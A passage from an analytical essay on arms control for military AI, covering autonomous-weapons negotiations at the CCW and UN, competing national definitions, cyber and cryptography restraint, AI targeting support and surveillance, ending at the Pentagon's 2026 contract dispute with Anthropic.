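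A year earlier, the United States (2025) had urged other countries to endorse a set of draft articles on autonomous weapons, which eleven states then supported. These articles mostly apply the existing law of war to the new weapons. A weapon that can't be aimed at a military target, for example, is already illegal whether or not it uses AI. The United States was therefore willing to support written prohibitions only if it already accepted them.

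India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatizing new technology, noting that states live in "different security realities". Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support and did not mention a treaty. China was vaguer still, supporting the development of rules within the CCW and hoping for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly cannot make a treaty, but it votes by majority, so it shows where governments stand when one of them cannot stop the rest. Its First Committee has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The wording of the last three became steadily more demanding:

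| Year | In favor | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Complete the elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Advance to negotiations on an instrument |

*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) describes the 2025 request and criticizes it as too modest. A year later, the committee asked for much more without losing support. The five opponents in October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

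Russia explained its 2024 vote partly by objecting to the forum. It accused the resolution's sponsors of trying to move the subject from Geneva to New York, and called the CCW, where Russia has a veto, the only suitable place for it. But Russia also voted against the 2026 resolution, which asked the CCW itself to negotiate, so the choice of forum can explain only part of its opposition.

The United States voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 but opposed the one in 2025. It made the same switch on the resolution about military AI in general. The change of president probably explains both switches, but American reluctance to accept a binding treaty is much older.

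The 163 votes in favor also somewhat overstate states' willingness to give up such weapons, since most of those states have none and a vote for talks commits them to very little.

### Armed states that still want rules

Military value alone does not decide a state's position, since several countries with a use for autonomous weapons do not oppose a treaty. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report, Ukraine, China and Iran were among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. Ukraine probably has more experience with autonomous drones than any country except Russia. In its *UNGA 1C80* statement, the Dutch government spoke of the "military necessity" of autonomous capabilities and also called for clear measures where existing law falls short.

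France and Germany are harder to classify. In October 2026 they joined about 50 states in asking for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). But Bot Mutiny's account of the conference lists both among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a nonbinding agreement. These reports may not conflict, because a government can want to negotiate an instrument without having decided whether it should be binding. At the preparatory meeting, France said it could support negotiations on "a future instrument" and was ready to compromise on the mandate, while Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument".

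The model from earlier can account for such states, because it compares a weapon's value to its owner with D, the harm from a rival having it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two countries each put V at 7 and A at 1. One expects to outbuild its rivals and sets D at 4. It ends up with 2 when everybody has the weapon, so it prefers that to a ban. The other has a neighbor with a larger army and sets D at 9. It ends up with −3, so it wants a ban, but it will keep buying drones until there is a ban. The United States, which expects to keep its lead in AI, may be in the first position, and so may Israel. Ukraine may be in the second.

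Russia's refusal is harder to explain this way. It has lost tanks, ships and aircraft to Ukrainian drones, so D must be considerable. It might still expect to gain more than it loses from autonomous weapons in a long war of attrition, or think that Ukraine's backers would supply them even if Ukraine had signed a ban. Belarus is not known as a leading builder of autonomous weapons, and its vote probably reflects its alliance with Russia more than its own forces.

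### Explanations other than value

The consensus rule explains why the conference has produced so little, with no new protocol agreed since 2003, but not why Russia or the United States wanted to refuse. It also makes the other states' positions less informative. A government that has doubts about a treaty can support it in public, get credit at home, and rely on Russia to block it. Some of the armed states that say they want rules may be doing this, although we can't tell which ones from the rule alone.

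States might also refuse because they expect others to cheat, since a ban on software would be hard to verify. If so, armed states would support a treaty that came with good inspections, and objectors would complain about the lack of them. At the preparatory meeting, Russia, the United States, Britain and India all gave reasons for caution, and none mentioned cheating or verification. Governments don't always give their real reasons, but if Russia wanted a ban and only doubted that others would obey it, it would probably have discussed what the ban should contain. Instead, it objected to putting prohibitions on the agenda at all.

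A third explanation is that the objectors do believe existing law is enough. A state with this view could own many autonomous weapons and still sign a treaty that restated the law, while refusing one that added to it. This fits the United States fairly well, since its draft articles roughly restate existing law. It fits the September report less well. Brazil said that the report failed to recognize an obligation that already follows from the law of war, which prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Repeating existing law adds no obligations, so if this explanation were right, the delegations that weakened this language had no reason to do so. They may have worried about how others would interpret it, since a rule that mentions autonomous weapons by name is easier to use against them than a general one.

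Russia's claim that autonomy makes fewer mistakes is worth considering, because tired and frightened soldiers make many. If a machine could tell a soldier from a farmer more reliably than a person can, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But the best figures from Ukraine measure how often a drone hits the vehicle its pilot chose, even if that vehicle was the wrong one, so they don't show whether machines identify targets better than people do. One would also expect states that believe the claim to welcome rules on testing and reliability, since these would favor accurate weapons over inaccurate ones. Yet the references to reliability and predictability were among those that disappeared from the September report. A state might answer that it prefers to set its own standards, but that is an objection to outside rules and has little to do with protecting civilians.

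The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer put part of the blame on the campaign for a ban. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they compared it with the campaigns against blinding lasers, land mines and cluster munitions, and argued that it had copied a strategy that did not suit autonomous weapons. Campaigners could photograph a land mine next to its victim, but autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have, and in 2021 there were few victims to show. Campaigners had also borrowed the argument that the weapon could not distinguish civilians from soldiers, which may become weaker every year as software improves. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer proposed arguing instead that a machine violates human dignity by deciding to kill someone, however accurately it does so. They wanted campaigners to seek a duty to keep weapons under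 human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

Rosert and Sauer anticipated Russia's reply that machines may be more accurate, but their diagnosis is less successful at explaining the refusal. A badly framed campaign should have trouble winning supporters, and this one has 163 governments. Løvold cites a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, in which 94 percent of British respondents supported one. The British government still stayed out of the 50-state appeal. The talks have also moved toward the approach that Rosert and Sauer recommended, since human control is now at the center of the agreed text, and the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross speak of a moral red line. Russia and the United States accepted the new language but still declined to be bound. Better framing might have more effect in countries in the middle, such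 as Britain, Japan and South Korea, where public opinion could in time change the government's position.

Military value therefore explains the leading developers' resistance better than the rival explanations do, if it includes the lead they expect to have as well as the weapon's usefulness. It does not explain the timing of the American votes, and the consensus rule makes it hard to tell how many other states agree with the leading developers. It also does not settle how much the objectors were asked to give up. The majority wanted to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so armies would have kept much of what they are buying.

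Negotiations outside the CCW would be a better test, because Russia could not block them and supporters could no longer count on it to do so. Løvold thinks serious states will now have to negotiate elsewhere, as they did for land mines. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September against splitting the talks, and India, Japan and South Korea also want them to stay in the CCW. Singapore told the same meeting that a binding treaty without the states most capable of building the weapons could hardly be effective. If value and threat matter as much as they do in the model, Austria and Mexico would quickly sign a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, and Ukraine would not sign it while Russia stayed out.

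## How the definition of a banned weapon decides what a ban costs

A government can support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving anything up if the ban's definition excludes every weapon it has or wants. China, Britain and France have each at some point defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that no army owned one. The United States has used a much broader definition but has long been reluctant to accept a treaty.

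### Four national definitions

In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable kind has five features:

- lethality, meaning "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means"
- autonomy, or the "absence of human intervention and control" from the start of a task to its end
- impossibility of termination, so that "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation"
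- indiscriminate killing, "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets"
- evolution, meaning that the device can learn by itself and "expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations"

China suggested that states could work toward a legal ban on systems with all five features, modeled on the protocol on blinding lasers. Some of these features are common on their own, since every army has lethal weapons and no one can stop a bullet once it is fired. But few generals would want a weapon with all five, and an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. China also described the list as open-ended. Because a banned weapon must have every feature on the list, adding more would narrow the ban.

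The weapons China considers acceptable can be highly autonomous, as long as people can suspend them at any time. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate them.

China had earlier sounded stricter. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, written for the CCW's 2016 review conference, warned that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start and could not effectively tell soldiers from civilians, and it supported a binding protocol on their use. The five features appeared in a 2018 paper that Lawfare said characterized the weapons very narrowly, with many exclusions. That April, China told campaigners that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them, according to Stop Killer Robots (2018).

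The list has probably not lapsed. China's *Working paper* (2025) neither repeats nor withdraws it. In September 2026 China joined the consensus on the expert group's report, which describes autonomous weapons much more broadly. But the report's description only identifies the weapons under discussion, and China did not commit to banning more of them by accepting it.

In its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, Britain's Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It called a machine that followed programmed rules "automated". Britain also said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. That promise was easy to make because no machine then understood a commander's intent. A House of Lords committee criticised the definition in 2018 for differing from those of most other governments. In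 2023 another Lords committee found that the government had no operational definition and recommended adopting one, but the government declined.

A ban based on the old British definition would require states to give up more today than in 2017. AI agents can now take a loosely worded goal and choose their own steps toward it, which is much closer to understanding intent than anything the ministry could have bought then.

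France told the CCW in 2016 that autonomous weapons implied "a total absence of human supervision", with no communication link to the chain of command, and that such weapons did not yet exist. Its defense minister, Florence Parly, promised in 2019 that France would not let a fully autonomous machine make life-and-death decisions. Since 2022, France, Germany and several other European countries have proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. France would therefore ban roughly the weapons it described in 2016.

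The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override. The Phalanx gun fits the definition when a ship's crew sets it to fire automatically. The Pentagon can use such a broad definition because the directive doesn't ban any of the weapons it covers. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve many of the weapons.

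This definition may change soon. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting.

A state may oppose a ban even if it defines the banned weapon narrowly. Stop Killer Robots reported that Britain and France rejected new law on fully autonomous weapons in April 2018. By their own definitions, neither had any such weapons to give up. They may have expected other states to widen the definition once negotiations began, and a treaty would have held them to the shared definition instead of their own.

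### Two tiers

Most proposals now follow a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In September 2026, Switzerland described it to the expert group as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The American delegate agreed that the text should contain both, and thought the current draft did this well. Governments that disagree about nearly everything else can accept this approach because it leaves open where to draw the line between the tiers.

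The expert group's working text of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It prohibits using those that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It also prohibits using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The law of war already forbids all of this, so armies would give up very little under these prohibitions.

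States could give up more under the lower tier. Under the December text, they should limit which types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. They should also ensure that it can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that either they can deactivate it in time or it will disable or destroy itself.

One would therefore expect the hardest bargaining to be over the lower tier, and much of it was. On the last day of talks in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted from the text. Tan reports that these included the language on predictability and reliability whose loss Brazil regretted, and a requirement that armies take ethics into account. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) highlights the deletion of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. The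 United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive contained provisions similar to some of those deleted in Geneva. The United States was resisting international rules that it already applied at home, while it was rewriting the domestic ones. Accepting the Geneva rules would have required little change in current practice but would have made it harder to relax the rules later, so the deletions preserved the freedom to do so.

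The upper tier also became narrower. The December text included a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons states could not use lawfully, with small exceptions for training and countermeasures. The chair dropped this paragraph on September 3. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken duties states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted its removal.

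Turkey, which makes armed drones, went further in limiting what it had accepted. According to a United Nations transcript of September 4, it said for the record that control and human judgment did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the paragraphs using "must" only reflected each state's existing obligations.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions. The first would prohibit developing or using weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

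The committee finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, since soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. Its reason for the second rule is that some objects are military targets only temporarily. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying commuters by the time a weapon reaches it.

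### One munition, seven rules

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an officer launches one to search a square ten kilometers on each side for two hours. The munition compares what its camera sees with a stored library of tanks and mobile radars, and attacks the first match without human approval. The officer can call it off by radio. It does not learn during the flight, and it destroys itself when the two hours are up.

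By China's list, the munition is lethal and perhaps autonomous, though the officer's choice of area and time probably counts as human control. It lacks the other three features. If a jammer cut the radio link, nobody could stop the munition, which would give it the third feature, but it would remain lawful because it still would not kill indiscriminately or evolve. Under Britain's 2017 doctrine, it was not an autonomous weapon, because matching shapes to a library doesn't require understanding anyone's intent. It was also outside France's 2016 definition because it had a radio link.

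The expert group's chair addressed almost exactly this case on September 4, 2026, before the group adopted its report. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group distinguishes between officers choosing a particular set of targets, such as one enemy formation, and officers giving the machine a class of targets to choose from. A weapon that chooses within a class counts as autonomous. The munition is therefore covered, but covered weapons are prohibited only if they can't be used lawfully. An area limit, a time limit and a self-destruct mechanism are the sort of safeguards the lower tier calls for.

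The Red Cross would also allow it, since tanks and radars are military by nature. If an engineer added the outline of a person carrying a rifle to the library, the Red Cross would ban the weapon completely, even though the casing, the warhead and most of the code would be unchanged. If the engineer added trucks instead, the Red Cross would still allow the weapon, but using it against a truck that only temporarily serves an army would break the second rule.

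| Rule | Library of tanks and radars | Library that also includes armed people |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on China's unacceptable weapons (2022) | Lawful | Lawful |
| Ban using Britain's definition (2017) | Lawful, "automated" | Lawful, "automated" |
| Ban using France's definition (2016) | Lawful | Lawful |
| US directive (2023) | Allowed, usually with senior approval | Allowed, usually with senior approval |
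| Expert group (2026) | Regulated | Regulated, unless it can't obey the law of war |
| Red Cross proposal (2026) | Regulated | Banned |
| Ban on everything that fits the US definition | Banned | Banned |

No government has proposed the last rule in quite this form, but it shows how much states would have to give up under a ban with a broad definition. In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, lists weapons that have long chosen their targets by signature: sea mines that detect the sound of a particular submarine, artillery rounds that scan for the shape of a tank's turret as they fall, and drones that follow a radar's beam to destroy the radar. Ford doubted that anyone could define the category well enough to ban it.

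Ford's doubt seems too strong, since the expert group has now agreed on a description. But his other objection, that software is hard to verify, applies fully to the Red Cross proposal, because whether the weapon in the example is legal depends on a single file in the library.

### What a wider ban gives up and gains

A narrow definition lowers what a state gives up, but it also lowers the protection that the state receives. The model from earlier can show both effects. Suppose that two identical states could each have four kinds of autonomous weapon, with these invented values:

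| Weapon | Net value to its owner (V − A) | Harm from a rival having it (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Unstoppable and self-evolving | −8 | 20 |
| Attacks people | 1 | 4 |
| Attacks vehicles | 4 | 5 |
| Shoots down missiles | 5 | 1 |

Neither state would build the first weapon anyway, and both would build the other three. A ban can start with the first weapon and then add the others one at a time:

| What the ban covers | Each state gives up | Each state is spared | Net gain |
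|---|---|---|---|
| Unstoppable weapons only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also weapons that attack people | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Also weapons that attack vehicles | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| All four | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The narrowest and widest bans leave both states no better or worse off. The narrowest changes nothing, and the widest takes away missile defenses that hardly threaten anyone, a loss that cancels the ban's gains. A forecast based only on what states give up would favor the narrowest ban. States that cared only about the net gain would choose the third ban, but in practice they might settle for the second, which achieves most of the gain, requires them to give up a fifth as much, and is less tempting to break.

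In its 2022 paper, China asked the expert group to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. These distinctions roughly match the rows of the table. China did not base its own definition of a banned weapon on them, but a negotiator who wanted a wider ban could start from them.

### Whether a narrow ban is worth having

Critics of narrow bans think they are worse than useless, because a list of forbidden weapons implies approval of everything else. China's paper explicitly calls the rest "acceptable". A government that has signed an empty ban can also tell its voters that it has dealt with the problem.

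Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, describes one such compromise in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Supporters and opponents of a ban met in Boston in late 2019 and considered allowing only autonomous weapons above a minimum weight and explosive payload. This would rule out swarms of tiny drones that could kill thousands of people, but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets similarly covered only projectiles weighing less than 400 grams.

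Russell thinks such an agreement would be better than nothing but far from ideal. States would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller and more agile weapons, and a black market would probably appear. Russell thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons succeeded partly because of their moral simplicity, which a weight limit lacks.

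*Taming the Terminator* (Chang, 2025) argues that comprehensive regulation faces too many geopolitical obstacles, and that states should begin by banning the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons. Nonbinding technical standards and domestic rules could cover much of the rest.

The best argument for acting early is that governments are bad at judging how much time they have. When Russell spoke at the CCW meeting in November 2017, the Russian ambassador replied angrily that autonomous weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish company had presented the Kargu, a small armed drone. A UN report described Kargus hunting down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. If the ambassador was sincere, Russia could have accepted a ban believing it would give up nothing for decades. It rejected new international law the following April, which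 suggests that it valued the option or expected the weapons sooner than its ambassador admitted.

Even an early ban will restrain armies only if it forbids something they may come to want. A ban on weapons that learn and change their own behavior in the field could do this, because such weapons would be useful against an enemy that changes tactics every week. China's list includes that feature but bans it only in weapons that also have four others, including indiscriminate killing. The ban would therefore allow a weapon that learned, operated without human control and could not be stopped, as long as it did not kill indiscriminately.

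The expert group's December text contains most of the same ideas, but as separate safeguards, so a weapon that failed any one of them would fall short. One concerns human control, another the ability to switch a weapon off or have it disable itself, and another the changes a weapon makes to its own mission through machine learning. The text says only that states "should" apply these safeguards, whereas China's list could lead to a binding prohibition and is stronger in that respect. But a treaty that banned weapons with any one of the last three Chinese features would be much deeper than one that banned only weapons with all five.

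Together, China's five features describe a machine its owner cannot control. Nobody can stop it. It kills whoever is in front of it, including the troops who launched it, and it develops abilities they did not expect. As with automated nuclear launch, states would have little reason to build it even without a ban, unless they did not realize what they were building.

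## Cyber operations, surveillance and targeting support

Spies, police and armed forces already use AI to break into computers, watch people and pick out targets for officers to approve. Governments would therefore lose far more by giving up these uses than by renouncing AI that nobody can stop, which would lose them little. Few states have offered to ban any of these uses. Governments have instead promised not to target certain groups or facilities, or signed principles that nobody can enforce.

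### What AI adds to hacking

Breaking into a well-defended network used to take skilled people days or weeks of mapping the network, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, stealing passwords and sorting through whatever they copied. AI agents can now do most of this. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made only a handful of decisions in each operation, though few of the attacks succeeded.

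Models have become much stronger since then. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists cyber operations among the important tasks for which American defense and intelligence agencies used Claude. Amodei runs Anthropic and had a contract to defend, but the agencies' use of the model is better evidence of value than anything they say in negotiations.

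### The pledge against commercial theft

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The pledge did not cover hacking for other purposes. Earlier that year, the United States had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the personnel records of some 21 million people from a government agency. The pledge would have allowed this because the records were useful to spies rather than companies.

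The United States said it had never stolen secrets for American companies, so by its own account it gave up nothing in the pledge. But it had broken into foreign companies, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden described National Security Agency (NSA) operations against the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. The pledge let such operations continue as long as no American competitor received the results.

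China had more to lose, and for a while it seemed to comply. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China. It counted about 60 break-ins in a month in early 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The pledge changed less than the totals suggest when judged against that trend, as Downs and colleagues recommend. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganization of the army, public exposure of the hackers and the threat of American sanctions had all contributed to the decline.

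By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, had said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology companies for China's Ministry of State Security, and China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war. If the threat of sanctions had been holding China back, it had much less effect once the United States was imposing tariffs anyway.

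### Norms for critical infrastructure

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN on eleven norms for behavior in cyberspace. For example, states should not damage critical infrastructure on which other countries' citizens depend, or attack the emergency teams that respond to hacking. The norms are voluntary and apply in peacetime. The infrastructure norm covers only acts that already violate a state's obligations under international law.

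On December 23, 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

A state can also break such a norm without anyone noticing. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years. In the earlier model, five years was the longest delay in detection that the ban on power grid attacks could survive. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt the networks in a future crisis. Access alone is not damage, so China could deny breaking the norm even if the report was correct.

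These promises forbid hacking for certain purposes and against certain victims, but a state could keep all of them and still build the best hacking tools in the world.

### Why the NSA asked companies to stop breaking codes

Encryption protects bank transfers, software updates and most private messages. A government that could break it could read a rival's traffic, but would be seriously vulnerable if the rival could do the same. AI has recently made breaking encryption more likely. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

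Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

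The NSA asked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to pause their AI-powered cryptography work. According to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, Google's nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI has paused too. In the joint statement, the two companies say they have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods, and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks. They do not mention a pause, and they endorse the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

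The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research seems intended to control the capability rather than eliminate it. Geo News reported that the agency is considering rules that would give it the first look at any significant result and require security clearances for the most sensitive work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any remaining research confined to a small team that coordinates with it. The NSA does not offer to limit its own code-breaking in any of these accounts. The request is therefore closer to non-proliferation than to forswearing, because the agency is trying to stop others from acquiring a capability it may keep.

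But on December 2 the NSA publicly urged everyone to move to the newer standards, sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. Each foreign ministry that takes this advice becomes harder for the NSA to read, so an agency that only collected secrets would avoid giving it. The NSA is also responsible for protecting American systems, and the American economy depends on encryption at least as much as its rivals' economies do. In the model's terms, D is so large that the agency will give up part of V to reduce it. It can still keep much of V, because many organizations will take years to switch, and messages that an agency has already recorded under the old encryption will stay readable even after their senders upgrade.

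Keeping such a secret is dangerous. The NSA exploited a flaw in Windows for years and told Microsoft only shortly before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool in April 2017. A month later, North Korean hackers used the tool in an attack that hit more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals. Intelligence officials now fear that China could steal the AI companies' work in the same way, VandeHei found.

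The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. The short American lead is one of the agency's problems. Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the pause, and some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide who sees such findings and when. He and Soghoian could both be right, because a government may be entitled to control a discovery even if it cannot keep it from others for long.

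### From a sensor to a decision to strike

Before an army fires at a distant target, someone has to find it, identify it, check it against other information, choose a weapon and get permission. Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain. AI can search drone and satellite images for vehicles, compare them with intercepted signals, rank the candidates and suggest which unit should attack each one. An officer then approves or rejects the suggestion. American command plans divide the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act", and AI contributes most to the middle stage, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

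The main American system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyze drone video. A US Central Command official said it had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on February 2, 2024. Researchers at Georgetown University studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison comes mostly from exercises, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would be valuable to an army.

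Part of the time saved is time people would otherwise spend considering each target. One American soldier told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. At those rates, he would have 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined every target independently.

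AI that advises on lethal force escapes most proposed rules on autonomous weapons because a person gives the order. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, object that software can shape a decision to kill without carrying it out. They warn that a model trained on pictures of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that commanders may defer to it when it is wrong. They therefore propose the same scrutiny for AI that advises on lethal force as for AI that applies it. The deletion of human target review from the Geneva text in September 2026 moved away from such scrutiny.

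A ban would also be nearly impossible to verify. As Fujimoto and Benz point out, experts have no accepted test for AI systems comparable to the sensors that identified banned Soviet missiles. Targeting software runs on the same classified networks as maps, logistics and messages, and often uses the same general models they do. An inspector could confirm that no AI was involved only by seeing how an army plans its battles.

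### Declarations on responsible military AI

States have instead accepted principles for these systems. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which nearly 60 countries came to support. It calls for testing, training, and senior review of the riskiest uses, but it isn't legally binding. A separate series of summits with a similar purpose, known as REAIM, began the same month.

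| Summit | States that endorsed the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Reuters reported that the signatories at A Coruña, Spain, included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. They endorsed 20 principles, including that people remain responsible for AI-powered weapons, that chains of command be clear, and that states share information about their oversight where national security permits. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice between accepting limits and staying free of them as a prisoner's dilemma.

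The description fits a ban better than it fits this text. A state that tests its software and keeps its chain of command clear does not fall behind one that doesn't, and would probably fight better. The United States would have had to change very little to follow the principles, since it had written similar ones three years earlier. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how much it values targeting support. It looks more like the two American reversals at the UN in 2025, which followed the change of president. Ukraine signed while using such software every day in a war, so it evidently did not expect the principles to hinder that use.

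### Why states rarely renounce surveillance

Cameras, phones and bank cards produce more information than any police force can review. East Germany's secret police needed tens of thousands of informers to follow a small part of the population. AI can transcribe calls, recognize faces and link a person's movements to purchases and friendships, so a government can watch far more people with far fewer staff.

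Authoritarian governments can use AI surveillance to stay in power. Leaked Chinese documents show that a policing system in Xinjiang flagged more than 24,000 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and that officials sent over 15,000 of them to internment camps. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues, compared Chinese localities and found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after protests, and that the purchases made later protests smaller or rarer. This is unusually good evidence of value because it measures what the technology did for its buyers.

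Democracies want AI surveillance for other reasons, such as finding terrorists, fugitives and missing children. The political scientist Steven Feldstein surveyed 176 countries in 2019 and found that about half of the advanced democracies used some form of it, a larger share than among closed autocracies. Richer countries can afford more cameras, and the survey did not measure whether governments used them lawfully. But the results suggest that elections alone don't make a government want to give up AI surveillance.

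No treaty is likely to limit domestic surveillance. France loses almost nothing when China watches its own citizens more closely, so D in the model is close to zero and China could not offer France anything by stopping. Limits have to come from a country's own courts, legislature and voters. Even the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which is legally binding, does not require its members to apply it to activities that protect national security.

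Spying on foreigners harms other states, but they can rarely tell when it has stopped. After Snowden revealed that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, Germany sought a mutual no-spying agreement with the United States. The United States refused and instead set its own limits, while continuing to collect data in bulk. Obama announced in 2014 that it would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose, and that it would use data collected in bulk for only six purposes, including counterterrorism.

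### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried to get the US government to give up two uses of AI by contract. Its agreements with the Pentagon excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to add language permitting "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept it.

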